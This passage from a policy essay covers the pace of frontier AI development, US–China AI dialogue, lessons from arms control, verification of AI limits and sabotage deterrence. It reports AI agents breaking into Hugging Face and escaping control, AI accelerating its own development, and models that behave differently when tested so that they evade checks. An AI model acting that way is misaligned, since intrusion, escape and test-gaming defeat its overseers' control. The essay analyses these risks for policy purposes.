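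A lead also makes people safer only if companies use the time for precautions. Some leading developers have already cited competitors as a reason for weakening their promises to pause. If companies never think their lead is large enough to slow down, a larger one may only produce more powerful models sooner.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 several of the competing companies asked for more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

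Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then seek an agreement that included China. He did not ask companies to stop training models. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support, but Trump dismissed the warnings as a "sick conspiracy".

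Amodei accepts a version of the argument from competition. He says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and that if they slow down more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei also wants tighter chip controls and better protection against theft, which he thinks could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

The New Indian Express describes a tension between slowing American AI development and widening the lead over China. The two are compatible in principle, since a lead that grew from four months to eight would give American developers four more months to work on safety. But measures that slow China are likely to make Beijing less willing to limit its own development.

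*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would govern the wider pace of development. Amodei called a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Critics distrust the plan for opposite reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition encourages recklessness but objects to letting the leading company set the pace, especially while it prepares to go public. Blaze Media recalls that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears that now look exaggerated. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate and that its race to build superintelligence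 pushes others to join. These objections support letting an independent regulator set the pace, but they don't show that the present pace is safe.

### The overtaken leader and the hasty leader

The best argument for looser rules is that a careless rival could overtake a careful leader. Suppose American developers paused for a year to make their models more reliable. A Chinese developer that kept going might pass them after four months, test its model less and publish the weights. American defenders would then face attackers with a better model than their own, and the pause would have prevented nothing. Beijing's refusal to slow down makes this possible. The Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's safety index also scored worse on average than the American-owned ones.

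This scenario requires the follower to get ahead as well as catch up. A company that learns partly by distilling the leader's models can catch up more easily than it can get ahead. China also has much less computing power than the United States, which has 74 percent of the world's compute, according to a White House report that Kumari cites. A short American slowdown is therefore less likely to let China take the lead, but these obstacles would matter less in a long one.

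The case for stricter rules is strongest when the leading country's haste creates the danger. Alex Turner warned New York's council that the United States could be building its own adversary, by which he meant AI that its makers can't control. If an American laboratory built such an AI, America's lead over China would have brought the disaster forward. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that Turner thinks OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down on their own, but that the United States and China will also have to coordinate.

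A country that rushes to stay ahead in AI can also help its rivals. Each new American model gives them a better one to steal, or to copy by training their own models on its outputs. Adversaries can also use the models directly. *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes September headlines about Iran using Anthropic's AI to target US Navy warships and the Houthis using it to try to build ballistic missiles. The headlines don't show that either succeeded because of AI, but they make it hard to assume that a stronger American AI industry automatically leaves America's enemies weaker.

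A long unilateral pause makes the first scenario more likely, while weak testing and security make the second more likely. A government can respond to both by requiring better testing and security now and seeking limits on the pace of AI development that also apply to China.

### Evidence that would favour one side

Better measurements could settle some of this dispute.

| What to measure | Result that would favour looser rules | Result that would favour stricter rules |
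|---|---|---|
| American lead in dangerous abilities | A few weeks | A year or more |
| Delay that a rule causes | Months for each model | Days or weeks |
| Chinese progress after an American slowdown | Continues at the same pace | Slows as well |
| Use of the extra time | Little new safety work | Repairs to serious faults |
| Source of serious incidents | Mostly independent foreign models | Mostly American models or copies of them |

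The burden of compliance should be the easiest of these to measure. Companies could record how many days each legal requirement delayed a model and how much staff time compliance took, and auditors could check the figures. California's law has covered the largest developers since January 2026, and American models still made some of their fastest recorded gains in hacking that spring. This suggests that reporting duties don't slow development much, but it doesn't show what a stricter law would do.

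## Can rival governments agree on limits, and keep AI from terrorists?

The United States and China could probably agree on some measures to keep dangerous AI models from terrorists, because neither country gains if a terrorist group gets one. Limits on their own AI development would be much harder to negotiate and check. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but by early December they had published no binding limits.

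### The shared interest

Because most of the best models are American or Chinese, terrorists who want a capable one will probably look to these two countries, and they need to get it from only one of them. Suppose each country has a 20 percent chance of letting a dangerous model reach a particular group. If the two chances are independent, the group has a 36 percent chance of getting a model. If only the United States lowers its chance of a leak to 5 percent, the group's chance falls to 24 percent. If both countries do, it falls to just under 10 percent.

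Chan suggests that the two governments agree on common safeguards, share information about people who try to misuse models, and set up a hotline. The hotline would help if, for example, terrorists attacked an American bank and made the attack look Chinese. Zheng Lefeng, in the same collection, thinks this kind of cooperation is easier than a military or economic agreement because neither government has to restrain its own AI development. Zheng also argues that two countries are not enough and wants them to take their agreements to the United Nations.

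Washington and Beijing don't always agree on who is a terrorist. In 2020 Washington removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that Beijing blames for attacks, from one of its terrorist lists. An American company that gave Beijing the names of suspicious users might therefore help it pursue dissidents. Sharing attackers' methods without their names would avoid most of this problem.

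### What stands in the way

Semafor reports that some Americans who see value in AI talks with China are wary of trusting Beijing, that others think talks could backfire, and that opinion doesn't divide neatly by party. Each government also suspects the other's motives. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Chinese officials see American calls for restraint as a way for the United States to stay ahead.

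New US chip controls make agreement harder. Washington announced its limits on renting chips abroad on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

Open-weight models are also part of Chinese and American industrial policy. Free models win foreign users for Chinese companies and put pressure on American competitors' prices. After DeepSeek released its open R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in a day. The American government's July 2025 AI plan encouraged open models too. But the best American models are mostly closed, so a ban on publishing the most capable weights would hurt Chinese companies more. Qi Haotian, another of Chan's co-contributors, wants cooperation to target specific dangerous uses without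 broad limits on the spread of AI.

Talks about safety can also reveal what a country's models can do. If American officials explained how they test a model's ability to attack power stations, their Chinese counterparts might learn which attacks American models can carry out and which ones the tests miss. Chan suggests sharing examples of prompts and outputs from attempted misuse, but these could help the other country's hackers. The governments could start with less revealing information, such as a warning that a group has tried to buy a particular kind of DNA.

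### What the two governments said in 2026

Keeping AI from terrorists and criminals was an explicit American aim from the start. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Lawder reports, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. China's Foreign Ministry described the result more generally, saying the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

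US and Chinese officials discussed AI again in September, alongside trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". Xi then visited Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

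In China's account of the same visit, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Neither "jointly prevent" nor "exchange views" commits anyone to a particular action, though the first sounds stronger.

The incident channel is more concrete. However, Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has made clear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other. If escaped American agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese ministry's computers, an early call might stop Beijing from treating the accident as an attack.

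Bessent described the American aims most fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

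In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them.

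Bessent told CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of this. He first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker, because it would allow a general to approve an operation and let AI choose every target in it.

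VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

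| Commitment | Published text | Legally binding | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Yes, in separate statements | No | See whether officials meet |
| Incident channel | Yes, but it doesn't define an incident | No | See whether warnings arrive |
| Joint guardrails | No | No | No method announced |
| Human involvement in military decisions | No | No | No method announced |

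A commitment that isn't legally binding can still be useful, and officials who know each other can prevent a crisis without a treaty. The US and Chinese militaries have been talking more. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they held two days of talks on crisis communication in early November and were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, though progress was slow.

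Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing on what counts as an "incident", and naming officials on each side to call, would be a modest but real result. A treaty looks unlikely for now, because Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### What older agreements can teach

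Both countries already have binding duties that cover some of the worst uses of AI. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, whether or not AI helped design them, and United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 requires governments to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The table compares these two measures with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

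| | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Resolution 1540 (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Nuclear weapons and the material for them | Biological agents and toxins without a peaceful purpose, and equipment for using them as weapons | Non-state actors' access to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
| Whom it binds | Nearly every state, but not India, Pakistan or Israel | Nearly every state | All members of the United Nations |
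| Verification | International inspectors measure nuclear material and visit sites | No routine inspections | States report on their own laws to a committee |
| Results | Nine states have nuclear weapons, fewer than many people feared in the 1960s | States no longer openly defend such weapons, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme | Many states passed new laws, but enforcement varies widely |

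Agreements only partly explain these results. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons had an ally's protection, for instance, and biological weapons are hard to control in war.

Nuclear inspections work partly because inspectors know how much material they are looking for. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount doesn't change from year to year. But the compute needed to train a dangerous model is falling. If it keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 4,000 chips today will take 500 in two years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering any limit on chips, and each reduction would bring more harmless users under the limit.

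The treaty also offered states help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up the bomb. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), two American critics of AI arms control, warn in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that such bargains can spread the technology they are meant to contain, as earlier peaceful nuclear programmes sometimes did. India, for example, used plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada in its 1974 nuclear test. An AI agreement could reduce this danger by offering hosted services, DNA screening or help defending hospitals, none of which requires handing over the weights of a leading model.

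The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents according to their purpose, an approach that suits AI because it also has many peaceful uses. But purpose is hard to inspect. Negotiators spent years on a system of checks for the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The Soviet programme shows that a determined government can hide biological weapons work under a treaty without inspections.

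Resolution 1540 is probably the best model for keeping AI from terrorists. It requires each government to control people and companies on its own territory, so governments don't have to count their rivals' chips. A similar resolution on AI could require states to protect the weights of the most capable models, test models before companies publish them, and make DNA suppliers screen their orders. Poor countries would need help with this, and a state that sponsors armed groups might only pretend to comply.

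The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. A similar scare might make an AI resolution possible, but any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, could veto one.

### Checking limits on AI

Limits on the governments' own development would need stronger checks, because each would fear that the other was cheating. Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support the research ban in his team's proposed halt to superintelligence development. Some would also work for narrower agreements. The proposal combines these measures with controls on chips, because AI could still advance through better methods and data if only chips were limited.

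Chip accounting would start at the few factories that make advanced chips. Each chip would get an identity number, and its owner would report where it was and when it moved. Inspectors could then check a random sample.

If 1 percent of the declared chips in a large data centre are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of discovering it. This method can't detect chips that nobody declared, so governments that sign an agreement would also have to find the chips that smugglers have already moved or accept that they exist.

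Inspectors would check how data-centre owners use their chips. Large sites are hard to hide, since 100,000 H100 chips need as much electricity as roughly 100,000 American homes. Inspectors could use software that examines power use and memory traffic to estimate whether the chips are training a model or answering requests. They could also require owners to submit training code for review, which might expose a banned method that a secret team had invented on a small cluster and then brought to a large, monitored one.

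Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal projects that leave few physical traces. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests asylum for informants' families and rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. A researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by inspectors, but its presence could frighten an honest witness into silence.

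Large secret projects are more likely than small ones to have an informant. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance a year of revealing the project, independently of the others. A project with 200 people then has an 87 percent chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 people has an 18 percent chance. If AI does most of the research, a government could run a significant project with the smaller team.

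Checks on research at declared companies could include resident auditors, like the inspectors the United States has stationed at its nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could also review code and report only possible violations, which would help protect commercial secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the system had received all the code and that nobody had tampered with it.

| Check | What it could reveal | What would escape it |
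|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Missing chips at declared sites | Undeclared chips, including smuggled ones, and very small clusters |
| Data-centre inspection | Banned training at known sites | Secret sites, and banned work disguised as permitted work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams and research done mostly by AI |
| Code review and resident auditors | Banned research at declared companies | Work on personal or hidden machines |
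| Tests of finished models | Unexplained jumps in ability | Models that nobody declares, or that behave differently when tested |

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Existing treaties offer some help. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows inspections of any site at short notice, though no state has ever used that right. A government could also misuse these powers to watch political opponents or suppress legitimate research. Scher thinks that even with imperfect checks, a ban might reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level because most people and companies obey the law, but calls this figure speculative.

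Terrorists would escape most of these checks, since they can run a published model on a few chips. A limit on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would help more, and would be unusually easy to verify, because anyone could download a published model and test it. The governments would still need to agree on the tests in advance and protect the unpublished weights from theft.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

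In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

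The sabotage could begin with spying and covert attempts to disrupt a model's training. If these failed, a rival could hack the data centre's power supply or cooling systems, and finally bomb the site. A government that expected this would have less reason to make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states make these steps clear in advance and build data centres away from cities. They also want controls on chips and model weights to keep AI from terrorists, who have no comparable data centre to lose.

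The first objection concerns detection. A rival has to discover the project in time and then succeed in stopping it. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a government, a failed bid costs it 10, and its rivals stop the bid with probability q. Its expected gain is:

100 × (1 − q) − 10 × q

The bid is worthwhile unless q, the chance that rivals stop it, is above about 91 percent. If failure means a loss of 100, rivals need only a 50 percent chance of stopping the bid to deter it. Severe punishment can therefore make up for poor detection, but it also makes war more likely. Researchers might achieve a breakthrough through better methods, without an obvious increase in chips, which would leave rivals little time to notice.

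It is also hard to decide what counts as a bid for dominance, because AI development is gradual and has many peaceful uses, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Setting the threshold too low would invite attacks on ordinary companies, but a rival might win if it is too high. Governments could instead name specific acts, such as letting AI improve itself without human supervision. But Amodei wrote in September that AI had already begun to speed up its own development, so governments would still have to agree on how much supervision is enough.

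Sabotage could also escalate. A government that lost a data centre worth billions of dollars might attack one in return, and it might blame the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack. Supporters can reply that rivals are likely to consider sabotage anyway, so discussing the rules beforehand is safer. This is a good argument for the incident channel and clear warnings, but a weaker argument for relying on threats when agreed inspections are possible.

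### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg reject international limits altogether. They argue that China would break an agreement, as Germany broke the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union broke arms control agreements, while American courts would make American companies comply. They also argue that Beijing wants limits because it is behind, and slowing everyone down would give it time to catch up.

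They also think meaningful verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a deceptive email, and inspectors would have nothing to count. A treaty could help a side that cheats, since the cheater would keep learning about the restricted systems after the other side stopped. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny rivals chips, chipmaking tools and expertise, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

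The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their warning about cheating, but the treaty it violated had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles did, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Russia later broke the treaty, years after the inspections had ended, but American intelligence noticed. To be practical, an agreement must allow a country to discover serious cheating early enough to respond. An AI agreement might do this for very large data centres but not for small research projects.

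Their objection to inspection is also much stronger for using models than for training them. An inspector can't tell what someone will later ask a model to do, but training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips. Their preferred policy depends on tracking these chips, and they admit that current enforcement lets some through. If the United States learned to track chips well enough to keep them from China, it would have solved much of the problem of counting them for a treaty.

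Being behind also gives China no obvious advantage in an agreement. A limit that both countries kept could preserve the American lead, which is one reason Beijing might refuse it. If China cheated, the United States could withdraw, and it would lose little if it had kept developing its security and testing.

The case against cooperation is weakest on terrorism. If the United States secures its models and screens DNA orders, it is safer even if China does neither. American companies don't have to slow their development to match a promise that Beijing might break. Washington could warn Beijing about a planned attack without revealing how the best American models work, and could stop sharing if Beijing misused the information.
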